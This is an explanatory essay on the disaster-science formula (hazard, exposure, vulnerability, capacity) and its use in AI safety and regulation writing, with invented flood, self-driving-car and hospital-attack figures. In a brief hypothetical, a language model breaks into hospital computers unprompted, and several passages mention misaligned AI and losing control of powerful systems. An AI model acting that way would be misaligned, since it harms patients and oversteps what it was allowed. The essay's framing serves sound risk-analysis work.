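# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability: the disaster-risk formula applied to AI

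## How disaster science breaks risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity

Disaster risk is the harm that a community stands to suffer from floods, earthquakes, industrial accidents and other dangerous events. Researchers explain its size by separate factors: the dangerous event or source itself (the hazard), the people and property within its reach (exposure), and how easily those people and things come to harm (vulnerability). Many add the ability to manage the event and recover from it (coping capacity). The most common short form is:

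Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Governments, insurers and aid agencies use this breakdown to map danger and decide where to spend money. Since 2018, writers on existential risk, machine-learning safety and AI regulation have also applied it to artificial intelligence. They adopted its settled definitions and inherited some unresolved disputes, mainly about where coping capacity fits in the breakdown.

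### The terms, on one river

The standard vocabulary comes from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). A working group of government-appointed experts drafted it, and the General Assembly adopted their report in February 2017. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines the term as the potential loss of life, injury, or destroyed or damaged assets that a system, society or community could suffer in a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The definition does not specify the function. PreventionWeb's *Hazard*, a page on UNDRR's public information site, expresses risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, and omits capacity.

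UNDRR's *Hazard* defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. Analysts describe a hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability. For a town beside a river that sometimes bursts its banks, the hazard is the river's tendency to flood, including which streets the water reaches, how deep it gets and how often it floods. This hazard exists even in dry years. UNDRR's *Hazardous event* (2017) uses the term "hazardous event" for a single occurrence at a particular place and time, such as one flood.

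Hazards can be technological as well as natural. UNDRR counts dam failures and factory explosions as technological hazards, and PreventionWeb adds "cyberhazards". UNDRR does not count armed conflict as a hazard.

UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines exposure as the people, infrastructure, housing, production capacities and other tangible human assets in hazard-prone areas. It is usually measured by counting these, such as the houses on a flood plain, the people in them and the electricity substation. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* points out that if nothing stands on the flood plain, there is no flood risk, however severe the flood.

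Two houses standing in the same metre of floodwater are equally exposed, but one with a concrete ground floor and electrical sockets at shoulder height is less vulnerable than one with chipboard floors and a boiler in the cellar. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines the term as the physical, social, economic or environmental conditions that make a person, a community, property or a system more likely to suffer when a hazard strikes. The term therefore applies to the owners as well as their houses. A family with savings and insurance may be back to normal within months, while their uninsured neighbours may never recover.

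UNDRR's *Capacity* (2017) defines capacity as all the strengths, attributes and resources a community, organisation or society can use to manage and reduce disaster risks. Coping capacity is the narrower ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions, risk or disasters with the skills and resources they have. In the town, this would be a river gauge that somebody reads at night, a fire brigade with boats, and enough builders and money for repairs. UNDRR adds that coping capacity needs awareness, resources and good management in normal times as well as during disasters. For example, the fire brigade needs funding in dry years to be available when the town floods.

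### The flood in numbers

The figures for this town are invented. In any year there is a 1% chance that the river floods it to a certain depth. The water reaches 10,000 houses worth 200,000 each, or 2 billion altogether, and destroys 30% of their value. One flood therefore costs 600 million, and the expected loss is

0.01 × 10,000 × 200,000 × 0.30 = 6 million a year.

The 6 million is the long-run average of losing nothing in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and 600 million in the remaining one. An insurer would have to collect roughly that average every year to break even. Engineers call a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year a hundred-year flood, but the chance of at least one during a thirty-year mortgage is about 26%.

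The town can bring the average down by working on any of the factors. In this table each measure halves one of them.

| | Yearly chance of flood | Houses reached | Share of value lost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town as it stands | 1% | 10,000 | 30% | 6 million |
| Dam upstream | 0.5% | 10,000 | 30% | 3 million |
| Zoning that clears half the flood plain | 1% | 5,000 | 30% | 3 million |
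| Raised floors | 1% | 10,000 | 15% | 3 million |

Each measure reduces the expected annual loss by the same amount, but they differ in how often floods come and how much each flood costs. With the dam, floods come half as often and each still costs 600 million. Either zoning or raised floors would cut the cost of each flood to 300 million without making floods less frequent. A council that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger has good reason to prefer zoning or raised floors, even though the expected loss is the same. If the town took every measure in the table, the expected loss would fall to 750,000 a year. UNDRR calls the risk that remains after such measures residual risk, and it is why a well-protected town still needs emergency services.

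Real rivers flood to many depths, so guidance from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR), a World Bank programme, estimates the damage from each size of flood separately. GFDRR's *Impact and risk* plots those damages against the chance, in any year, of a flood at least that large, and the area under the curve is the expected annual impact. The town might also face a thousand-year flood that reaches 15,000 houses and takes 60% of their value, a loss of 1.8 billion. The deeper water increases both the number of houses exposed and the damage to each one, so the factors in the formula are not fully independent.

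The probabilities are the least reliable input. The most intense events are the rarest, so historical records contain few or none, and local people may not remember one. PreventionWeb cites the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines as an example. Modellers compensate by simulating events, often thousands or tens of thousands, whose statistics match the historical record. This works for floods because they have a record to match.

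### What "probability times severity" leaves out

Engineers and company risk managers often use a shorter formula, in which risk is probability times severity. For the town, this is 1% of 600 million, which gives the same 6 million. But the shorter formula doesn't show how many houses are exposed or what share of their value they would lose. At the same price per house, the 600 million could come from 10,000 houses losing 30% of their value, 3,000 flimsy houses being destroyed, or 20,000 solid houses losing 15%. Moving or rebuilding 3,000 houses is feasible, but moving 20,000 probably isn't, so the dam looks better in that case.

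"Severity" in the shorter formula combines exposure, vulnerability and any coping capacity the town has. It also doesn't distinguish the severity of the flood from the severity of the loss. A metre and a half of water is the same hazard in a meadow as in a hospital basement, but it would usually cause a much greater loss in the hospital.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has had to correct this confusion among its own authors. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020), in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, told them not to use "risk" to mean probability, and not to write that climate change increases "flood risk" if they had looked only at the frequency or size of floods. The distinction matters because the hazard and the risk can move in opposite directions. If the chance of a flood in the invented town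 doubles to 2%, but half the households move away and the rest raise their floors, the expected loss falls from 6 million to 3 million. If instead the town doubles in size and the hazard stays the same, the expected loss rises to 12 million. Reisinger and colleagues found the same problem in finance, where studies of the "physical risk" from climate change often cover only changes in the hazard.

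Disaster researchers made a version of this argument decades earlier. Much of the older work concentrated on the extreme event, so its remedies were prediction and engineering. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner published a short article in *Nature*, *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*. They argued that large disasters had become more frequent over the preceding decades, with no sign of a geological or climatic change big enough to explain the increase. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, and that planners should start from that vulnerability. The idea goes back at least to the Lisbon earthquake and tsunami of 1755, after which Rousseau suggested in a letter to Voltaire that the city's crowded housing had added to the toll.

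The 1976 argument from disaster counts has gaps. Better reporting alone can raise the count, and population growth on dangerous land would now be classed as an increase in exposure rather than vulnerability. But other evidence also supports the conclusion that disasters depend on social conditions. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) describes how a heatwave harms low-income workers most, because they often work outdoors, live in poorly ventilated housing and lose relatively more from a missed day's pay. Human decisions also place people in danger. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, some of the housing rebuilt in Aceh, Indonesia, was in flood-prone areas, PreventionWeb reports. This is now the standard UN view, and PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* states that disasters "are not natural, they result from human choices".

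### Where capacity goes

Everyone agrees that the fire brigade and the builders matter. Practice varies on where to enter them in the formula.

Some authors divide by coping capacity, so that risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ coping capacity. If the town's present capacity counts as 1, and better warnings and faster repairs would raise it to 2, the expected loss drops from 6 million to 3 million. But capacity is hard to quantify. Researchers can count houses and survey damage, but they can assign a town a capacity of 2 only if they have already estimated how much loss its capacity prevents. The formula also gives a town with no capacity an infinite risk, even though a flood cannot destroy more than the whole town.

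Others count capacity as part of vulnerability. The World Bank's *Summary* of its method for counting people at high risk from climate hazards defines vulnerability as the propensity to be adversely affected or the inability to cope. Simpson and colleagues note that climate researchers have treated adaptive capacity as a component of vulnerability since the IPCC's Third Assessment Report of 2001. On this approach the formula needs no new term. If a day's warning lets residents carry their furniture upstairs, the share of value lost falls from 30% to perhaps 25%. But the 25% doesn't show how much of the town's protection comes from its walls and how much from its warning system.

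Sources draw the line between vulnerability and capacity differently. Reisinger and colleagues list early warning systems under vulnerability in their flood example, while PreventionWeb's *Capacity* lists them under capacity, among the things communities develop to resist disasters. An analyst who drew on both documents could count the same system twice. PreventionWeb also objects to treating capacity as merely the opposite of vulnerability, because poor and vulnerable people have knowledge, skills and social networks of their own. Households often control these resources more directly than they control the economic and political conditions that make them vulnerable, so building on these resources may be easier.

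The INFORM Risk Index gives capacity a factor to itself. The European Commission and a group of UN and humanitarian agencies produce the index to show which countries are most at risk of a humanitarian crisis. INFORM turns capacity around into "lack of coping capacity", so that a higher score is worse in every dimension, and combines three scores:

Risk = (hazard & exposure)^(1/3) × (vulnerability)^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

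The INFORM Risk index is the geometric mean of three dimension scores, or the cube root of their product. The dimensions have equal weight and the scale runs from 0 to 10, according to the *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024), a review by the European Commission's research service. The 2024 edition of the index used 74 indicators and covered 191 countries.

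An invented country with scores of 8, 4 and 2 has a product of 64 and an overall risk of 4, the cube root. If it halves its lack of coping capacity from 2 to 1, its overall risk falls by only a fifth, to about 3.2, whereas halving a factor in the flood formula halved the loss. The cube root damps every change, and a score of 4 doesn't represent a particular sum of money or number of lives, so the index can be used to compare countries but not to work out how much a dam is worth. As in the plain formula, a zero for any factor makes the overall risk zero. According to INFORM, there is in theory no risk from tropical cyclones if no cyclone is likely, nobody lives in the hazard zone, the population is not vulnerable, or the country's ability to cope and recover is ideal.

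INFORM's dimensions do not match UNDRR's terms, even where the names are the same. INFORM gives hazard and exposure a single score because a hazard that reaches nobody poses no risk. This score includes human conflict. It also includes physical vulnerability, since how well a building stands up depends on what hits it, so the town's raised floors would count under "hazard & exposure". "Vulnerability" covers only the condition of people and households, such as poverty and poor access to health care, while "lack of coping capacity" covers institutions and infrastructure. INFORM defends separating these two dimensions as useful for tracking the results of disaster-reduction work over time. The separation also helps distinguish responsibilities, because the agency that can train a fire brigade is seldom the one that can make households less poor. It is useful only if each measure is assigned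 to one dimension and kept there.

### Response as a determinant of risk

Simpson and colleagues want climate risk assessments to add a different fourth term to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They call it response, meaning what people do, or fail to do, about climate change. Unlike coping capacity, a response is an action a town takes, and it can be the wrong one. In one of their cases, Caribbean fishers whose open-water catches decline turn to the shallows and to methods that damage coral reefs. Reefs reduce wave energy by 97% on average, so losing them leaves the coast less protected from hurricanes. The fishers have often also drawn down the assets they would need to rebuild.

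The dam in the invented town could similarly fail to reduce the expected loss. Suppose it halves the chance of a flood to 0.5%, and developers, reassured, build another 10,000 houses downstream. The expected loss returns to 6 million, and a flood that gets past the dam now costs 1.2 billion. Geographers call this the levee effect. The ordinary formula gives the right answer once somebody counts the new houses, but it doesn't include the dam's effect on the decision to build them.

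The IPCC took up the idea more cautiously. In *Increasingly complex climate-related risks*, a diagram from its Sixth Assessment Report, risk still results from hazard, vulnerability and exposure, now "shaped by responses". A companion diagram shows responses modifying each of the three. This avoids double counting. If a dam matters only because it changes the chance of a flood and the number of houses exposed, it is already in the formula and should not be a separate term.

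Some harms from responses to climate change do not involve a climate hazard. An investor can lose money on a coal plant because of a carbon price, without any flood or heatwave. Reisinger and colleagues say the hazard-exposure-vulnerability concept does not generally apply to such risks, because the climate may play no direct part in them. An analyst could still treat the policy as the hazard and ask who is exposed to it and how badly it would hurt them, but that assessment would be separate from the one for the river.

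## How the formula was applied to AI, and whose vulnerability it measures

An analysis's element at risk is whatever it treats as exposed and vulnerable. In the river town, this was the householders. Writers who applied the formula to AI chose different elements at risk, often without saying so. Some ask how easily a catastrophe could destroy humanity, and others ask how easily an AI system harms a patient or a child. Machine-learning researchers often ask how easily something else disrupts the AI system itself. They all use the word "vulnerability", but because the element at risk differs, a measure that reduces vulnerability in one version may reduce the hazard in another.

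### Humanity as the element at risk

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, complained that research on such risks had concentrated on hazards, such as nuclear war or a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals. They borrowed a broader formula from disaster studies:

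Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The paper defines a hazard as an external source of peril, and a vulnerability as a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes humanity more likely to succumb. It defines exposure as the interface between the two, which is looser than the UN's count of people and assets in a danger zone. In the paper's summary, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die".

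They use the formula to argue that a modest shock could start the collapse of a civilisation if it is fragile enough. Historical studies of fallen civilisations give this argument some support. They exempt a few extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, because preparation would do little to reduce the harm.

AI is one of their main cases. They accept that researchers should work on aligning a superintelligent machine's goals with human ones, but note that much weaker systems could also contribute to disaster. AI-assisted surveillance might catch somebody engineering a pandemic, but the same tools would help a totalitarian government find its opponents and could reveal the location of nuclear forces that are kept hidden to help deter an attack. Unemployment, automated propaganda and cyberattacks might also leave people so distrustful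 that governments could no longer cooperate on climate change or dangerous pathogens. AI would then make humanity more vulnerable to other hazards, even if no AI system attacked anyone.

Liu and colleagues then sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they come about.

| Category | Source of the vulnerability | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Existing at all | People's constant need for food, water and air | Living on a planet with supervolcanoes |
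| Passive (for exposure, "indirect") | Omission | No asteroid defence programme | AI and nuclear power |
| Active (for exposure, "direct") | Negligence | Security flaws in computer chips used worldwide | War |
| Intentional | A deliberate choice | Software flaws that intelligence services know about and leave open | Nuclear weapons kept for deterrence |

Omission, negligence and intention are legal concepts, and the typology is meant to show where law and policy could help. A law can forbid an agency to stockpile software flaws, for example, though it cannot remove the human need for air. The paper also divides the passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. The lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes is a built vulnerability, weak global crisis management is an institutional one, and the public habit of treating disaster scenarios as a joke is a cultural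 one.

The paper lists misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI in general as an indirect exposure, and elsewhere names AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards. Some of this overlap is reasonable. A country that hands its power grid to an AI system adds a possible source of failure, becomes widely exposed to it and comes to depend on the system. The "intentional" label is harder to defend, since developers build AI on purpose but rarely set out to build misaligned AI. Multiplying scores for these entries would count AI three times, so the typology works better as a checklist of where to look for risks.

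### Four kinds of research and three terms

Machine-learning researchers wanted the formula for a different job, which was to explain how several kinds of technical work fit together. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divided the field into four areas:

- Robustness research helps AI systems keep working under attack or in unusual conditions.
- Monitoring detects dangerous behaviour, misuse and hidden functions.
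- Alignment research aims to make systems pursue the goals people intend.
- Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people run AI systems, including cyber defence and the quality of institutional decisions.

A footnote in the paper's appendix connects these areas to risk, which it describes as a hazard's prevalence times the amount of exposure times the hazard's harmful effect. In its example of a wet floor, a fan that dries the floor faster represents systemic safety. Warning signs represent monitoring, because people who heed them stay off the wet patch. Young adults represent robustness, because they are less physically vulnerable than elderly people and so face less risk. The footnote describes alignment as making systems inherently less hazardous but gives no wet-floor counterpart for it, though a tile that stays rough when wet would fit.

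In the footnote's floor example, the vulnerable party is an elderly person. In its AI version, robustness makes systems less vulnerable and alignment makes AI systems less hazardous, so the AI system is both the thing at risk and the hazard. "Vulnerability" can legitimately refer to either a person or a system, but a reader who confuses the two might conclude that making an AI system robust also makes people less vulnerable, and the footnote gives no reason to think so.

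Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, moved the formula into the main text and gave it more everyday examples. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), be built far from towns (exposure) and give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). A driver can slow down, choose safer roads or wear a seatbelt. The paper then pairs the parts of the formula with research areas.

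| Research area | Term it reduces |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Hazard: how common and how severe the model's own dangerous tendencies are |
| Monitoring | Exposure |
| Robustness | Vulnerability |
| Systemic safety | All three |

The last row differs from the wet-floor footnote, where systemic safety reduced only systemic hazards. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "systemic hazards" for dangers that come from the organisation or society around a system, such as a poor safety culture, and contrast them with inherent hazards, such as the toxic chemicals in a plant. Systemic safety's wider role makes sense because a company with a better safety culture might build less dangerous models, let fewer people near them and prepare its staff better for failures, and no single term covers all of these effects. The least obvious pairing is monitoring with exposure, because an alarm reduces exposure only if somebody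 acts on it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so it does not imply, as the flood formula did, that halving one factor halves the expected loss. They do allow an analyst to combine the risks from several hazards by weighting each by its probability. But "hazard" in their equation already includes prevalence, so an analyst who takes prevalence to mean frequency would count frequency twice.

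Their element at risk also varies between research areas. They describe anomaly detection, a monitoring technique that flags unusual behaviour, as reducing an operator's exposure, so the element at risk is a person. In robustness research, it is usually the model, which has to withstand an attacker or a strange situation. Their definition of exposure allows both, since it covers people, property and systems. An extended version of the equation divides by "ability to cope", which they say may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system.

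The pairing helps researchers explain which part of the problem a project addresses, and it gives funders a reason not to spend everything on one area. But its own proponents treat it as a rough guide. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every project to show a direct effect on a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many causes that feed back on one another.

Hendrycks later wrote a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). *Risk Decomposition*, a page on the book's website, begins with the probability of an adverse event times its severity, then adds exposure, vulnerability and ability to cope where there is enough information. In its example of an icy road, grit reduces the hazard, driving only when necessary reduces exposure, and a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. The element at risk here is the people in the car.

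### Patients, users and children

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, keep people in that position for most of their analysis. They start from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They think regulators need to supplement that definition by breaking a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability to see where to intervene. To show this, they compare three kinds of AI system.

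A system that looks for skin cancer is high in hazard. It may be at least as accurate as a doctor, but a missed cancer can kill the patient. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or advertisements people see online, are high in exposure. They may do little harm to any one user, but they influence everyone on some very popular platforms, so worries about privacy, addiction and manipulation apply to a huge number of people. Social robots that look after older people or help teach children are high in vulnerability. Their failures are mostly social, such as misreading an emotion, and they usually work in small, controlled settings, but the people they deal with are easier to harm than most.

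These ratings are judgements, and they are easy to dispute. People with suspected cancer are also vulnerable, and a detector that every hospital in a country adopts would have high exposure. The robot's hazard looks low if the worst outcome is an awkward exchange or an occasional bump, but higher if a lonely child's attachment to a machine counts as a harm. Zanotti and colleagues accept that the three components always interact. In their example, a recommender that puts shopping links into a social network may exploit its users' weaknesses, so vulnerability matters there as well.

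The comparison is still useful for choosing a remedy. Greater accuracy would help the cancer detector's patients a lot, but making the recommender slightly better would not shrink its enormous audience.

An AI system can put people at risk who don't use it. A doctor uses the cancer detector, and the patient suffers from its mistakes. Zanotti and colleagues also count the greenhouse gases from training and running AI models, which affect people who have never used one. In their account, as in the UN formula, there is no risk if any component is missing. They mention capacity only in a note, as usually part of vulnerability, and their examples of what reduces vulnerability to a volcano include shelters, evacuation plans and emergency supplies.

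Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, apply the same comparison to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. The list includes AI safety components for road traffic and for water, gas and electricity supplies, as well as systems used by law enforcement. They argue that the hazard alone seems enough to justify the label, whatever the exposure and vulnerability. This is doubtful for the electricity supply, where a failure is serious largely because so many households and hospitals depend on the grid. The same fault in a system that controls one farm's generator would hardly need special regulation. "High-risk" in the Act may mean that two or three components are high together.

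They are more persuasive on the limits of the method. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all difficult to estimate for general-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots. If nobody can foresee what people will use a model for, nobody can list its possible malfunctions and misuses, count the people exposed to them, or say how easily those people would be harmed. A regulator may know that somebody could use a model to write malicious software but have no sound way to estimate how likely that is before the model's release.

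### Response under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the Act sorts them by broad area of application and offers no clear method for assessing a concrete case. They propose using the framework that the IPCC and related researchers developed for climate risk. They add a proportionality test, a legal method for weighing competing values. They think the result could be used to implement the Act, judge how significant a risk is, and help organisations that deploy AI build their own risk management.

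*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model of this kind with four determinants: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Its example is software that helps courts estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazards are the software's opacity and its poor or misused training data, which can combine to produce discrimination. Ethnicity, economic conditions and education may make some people more vulnerable to this discrimination. Response covers governance and other measures that counter the hazards.

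Under exposure, however, the paper lists legal principles, including equality, transparency and the right of defence, rather than things that can be counted, such as houses on a flood plain. There is a case for listing principles, because a biased system can damage equality before the law even when no single defendant can prove that it lengthened his sentence. But defendants are the ones who could go to prison, and an assessment that lists only principles could miss how many of them the software scores each year.

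To work out the size of a risk, Ferrigno and colleagues combine likelihood with severity. Likelihood depends on the hazards and on how well the response counters them. Severity depends on the intensity of the hazards, the sensitivity of the "exposed asset" and the vulnerability of "the system and its users". The element at risk has changed again, because the exposed asset is now the AI system and its applications. The users of reoffending software are courts, so the wording no longer covers the defendant, whose ethnicity and poverty featured in the example.

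"Response" also has a narrower meaning in the AI version than in climate research, where Simpson and colleagues included actions that make matters worse. The AI version includes only existing measures that counter or reduce risk, and it factors them only into the likelihood. It therefore has no obvious place for an appeal court that corrects a wrong score within a week, because the court makes the harm less severe without making the error less likely.

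### When a sturdier model protects passengers

A self-driving car shows how much the choice of element at risk matters. Hendrycks and colleagues use stop signs to show why robustness is difficult. A sign may be tilted or partly hidden, printed on somebody's shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, and one mistake can cause a fatal crash. Attackers can also craft images that fool a vision system. As one defence, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking the car's cameras against each other for inconsistencies.

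Suppose somebody puts stickers on a stop sign. Human drivers still recognise it, but a self-driving car's vision system misclassifies it as a speed limit sign, and the car drives through the junction. Engineers then retrain the system so that it makes this mistake half as often.

If the element at risk is the driving system, the hazard is the doctored sign, exposure is how often cars encounter one, and vulnerability is how often the system misreads it. The retraining has reduced vulnerability. If the element at risk is the people in the car and at the junction, the hazard is a car that fails to stop, exposure is the number of people in its path, and vulnerability depends on things like seatbelts, airbags and age. In this case the retraining has reduced the hazard but not the passengers' vulnerability, so they will suffer just as badly when the car does fail to stop.

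The two descriptions are compatible because they cover successive stages of the same accident. Similarly, engineers who strengthen a dam make it less vulnerable to floods and reduce the hazard that dam failure poses to the town below.

Some invented figures show what happens when an analyst mixes the stages. A fleet of cars meets 1,000 doctored signs a year and misreads 20% of them. Of the resulting 200 missed stops, 5% end in a crash. Each crash involves two people, and each of them has a 10% chance of serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is

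1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 2 × 0.10 = 2 a year.

Halving the misreadings brings this down to 1, as would halving the chance of injury in a crash, for example with better airbags. The total is the same whether the 20% counts as the model's vulnerability or as part of the hazard to people, provided it appears only once. An analyst who took the 200 missed stops as the hazard and then multiplied by the model's 20% "vulnerability" would count it twice and get 0.4 injuries a year, a fifth of the true figure. Someone who credited the retraining with halving both the hazard and the vulnerability would make a similar mistake and predict 0.5 injuries instead of 1.

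A sturdier model can fairly be said to make passengers less vulnerable when it protects them from a hazard that exists without it. If vandals have removed a road sign, or a lorry is sliding across the ice towards the car, a competent human driver would be in danger too. A model that has stored the sign's location, or that steers well on ice, protects the passengers much as the raised floors protect people in the river town. But neither the doctored sign nor the stop sign on a shirt would endanger anyone if a competent human were driving. The danger in those cases comes from the car's own driving, so a better model makes the car less hazardous.

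The distinction is less clear for people outside the car. A pedestrian at the junction didn't choose the car and doesn't rely on it for protection as its passengers do. For her, it is simplest to treat the car as the hazard in all of these cases, and the model's quality as one factor in how dangerous the car is.

An attacker could also bypass the signs and take control of the steering by breaking into the car's ordinary software. Retraining the vision system would not prevent this, because the attack does not depend on deceiving it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this danger as a cybersecurity problem, which they place under systemic safety. Secure code makes the driving system less vulnerable to the intruder and the car less likely to become a hazard to everyone near it, but the passengers still depend on their seatbelts if the car crashes.

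Protecting the machine also protects people in the driving example, but not in every case. A military drone that keeps flying through radio jamming is less vulnerable and more dangerous to the people it targets. The same would be true of any AI system with harmful goals if its robustness also made it harder to stop. Anyone who claims that robustness research reduces risk by reducing vulnerability therefore needs to specify whose vulnerability they mean and what the system does when it works as designed.

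### The versions compared

| Version | Hazard | Element at risk | Place of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | An external source of peril, with AI as one case | Humanity, including the societies and natural environment it depends on | Within vulnerability, as missing defences and weak crisis institutions |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Attacks and rare events that an AI system faces; also the system's own behaviour | Usually the AI system; people in the wet-floor example | No term of its own |
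| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Any source of danger, by severity and prevalence, including the AI model itself | The AI system for robustness, its operator for anomaly detection | Divides the product in the extended equation |
| *Risk Decomposition* | Icy roads, in its example | People in the car | Considered as "ability to cope" |
| Zanotti and colleagues | Errors, malfunctions and misuse of AI systems | Mostly people, whether or not they use the system | Within vulnerability |
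| Ferrigno and colleagues | Opacity and poor or misused training data, in the court example | Legal principles in the example; the AI system and its applications in the calculation | Partly covered by "response", which affects likelihood |

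## Hazard: what is dangerous about an AI system, and how it is reduced

For the river town, the hazard was the river's tendency to flood, described by how severe the floods are and how often they come. Writers on AI use the word for at least four different things. Suppose a language model can find security flaws in hospital computers and write software that exploits them. "The hazard" might then mean:

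- the model's capability, or what it could do to a hospital if somebody asked or if it tried;
- its tendency to misuse that capability, for example by breaking into computers that nobody asked it to touch;
- a criminal who wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom;
- the attack itself, on one hospital on one night.

The attack is what UNDRR calls a hazardous event, like a single flood. The other three help explain why attacks happen and how bad they are. Capability limits how severe an attack can be, while the model's tendencies and the number of criminals mainly affect frequency. Some invented figures show how they combine. Each year 200 criminals ask the model for help with attacking a hospital. It helps 10% of them, and 5% of those it helps go on to launch an attack:

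200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1 attack a year.

The model also carries out 10 million ordinary tasks a year and attacks a hospital unprompted once in every 20 million tasks, which adds half an attack a year on average. The hazard is therefore one and a half attacks a year, each as strong as the model's software allows. The harm they do depends on the hospitals' defences and backups, which belong under vulnerability and coping capacity.

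Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats capability alone as the hazard. In Chin's example, the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin accepts that the line between a hazard and other sources of risk is partly subjective. This definition is practical because developers can test a capability before anybody misuses it. But capability is a better guide to how severe harm could be than to how often it would occur. The same model is more dangerous on sale to the public than in a laboratory with ten trusted users.

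Hendrycks and Mazeika count any source of danger as a hazard. In their terms, the model's tendency to break into computers unprompted is an inherent hazard, because it comes from the system itself, and managers who skip safety tests to keep up with a rival are a systemic hazard. They define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, which clearly describes the criminal. People disagree about whether an AI system can have intentions, and so whether it could be a threat in this sense. An analyst can count how often the system attacks without settling that question.

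### What the OECD and the UN call a hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI does lead to harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal protections, property, communities or the environment.

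UNDRR and the OECD classify the same situations differently. UNDRR separates a source of danger from the events it produces, while the OECD separates harm that has happened from harm that might happen.

| Situation | UNDRR's term | OECD's term |
|---|---|---|
| A model in use sometimes attacks computers unprompted | Hazard | AI hazard |
| It attacks a hospital, and staff stop it before it does any harm | Hazardous event | AI hazard, as a near miss |
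| It attacks a hospital, and a patient dies for lack of treatment | Hazardous event | Serious AI incident |

The OECD paper takes its definition of an "AI disaster" from UNDRR and the Red Cross, but bases its definition of an AI hazard on the proposed EU AI Act and discussions among OECD experts. It also counts AI-related risks as hazards if they could lead to incidents. Whether an event could plausibly lead to harm depends partly on whether anyone is within reach of it, so the OECD's term already includes some exposure. An analyst who multiplied OECD hazards by exposure in the disaster formula could count the same people twice.

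The definition suits the OECD's purpose of recording problems before they hurt anyone. Its monitor sorts news reports about AI into incidents and hazards. One entry, *Generative AI Drives Surge in Sophisticated Phishing Attacks Worldwide* (OECD, 2025), includes a *Forbes* article about criminals who use AI to harvest personal data and write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The entry labels the article a hazard because it describes a credible danger but no harm. Another report of AI-aided phishing on the same page counts as an incident because it links the messages to harm. The label can therefore depend on what a journalist included, and a rise in "hazards" may reflect more news coverage.

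UNDRR also keeps a standard list of hazards, which governments use to plan for disasters and record losses. The list currently has 281 hazards in eight groups, according to UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025). PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) gives the full list, and no hazard on it has AI in its title. The list is broad enough to include snakebite, space debris, cyberbullying, financial shocks and even armed conflict, which UNDRR's general definition of a hazard leaves out.

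The seven cyber hazards come closest to AI. They are malware, data breaches, denial of service, supply chain attacks, phishing and other social engineering, cyberbullying, and advanced persistent threats. Their short definitions in PreventionWeb's *Cyber Hazards* (2025) do not mention AI. An advanced persistent threat is defined as requiring an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources, so a novice who got the expertise from a language model would not fit this definition well.

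The omission came despite a warning. For *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note published by UNDRR, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked experts which of the 302 hazards then on the list could grow into a global catastrophe. The respondents named AI and climate change as important drivers missing from the list, and the note suggested that the coming update could take this into account.

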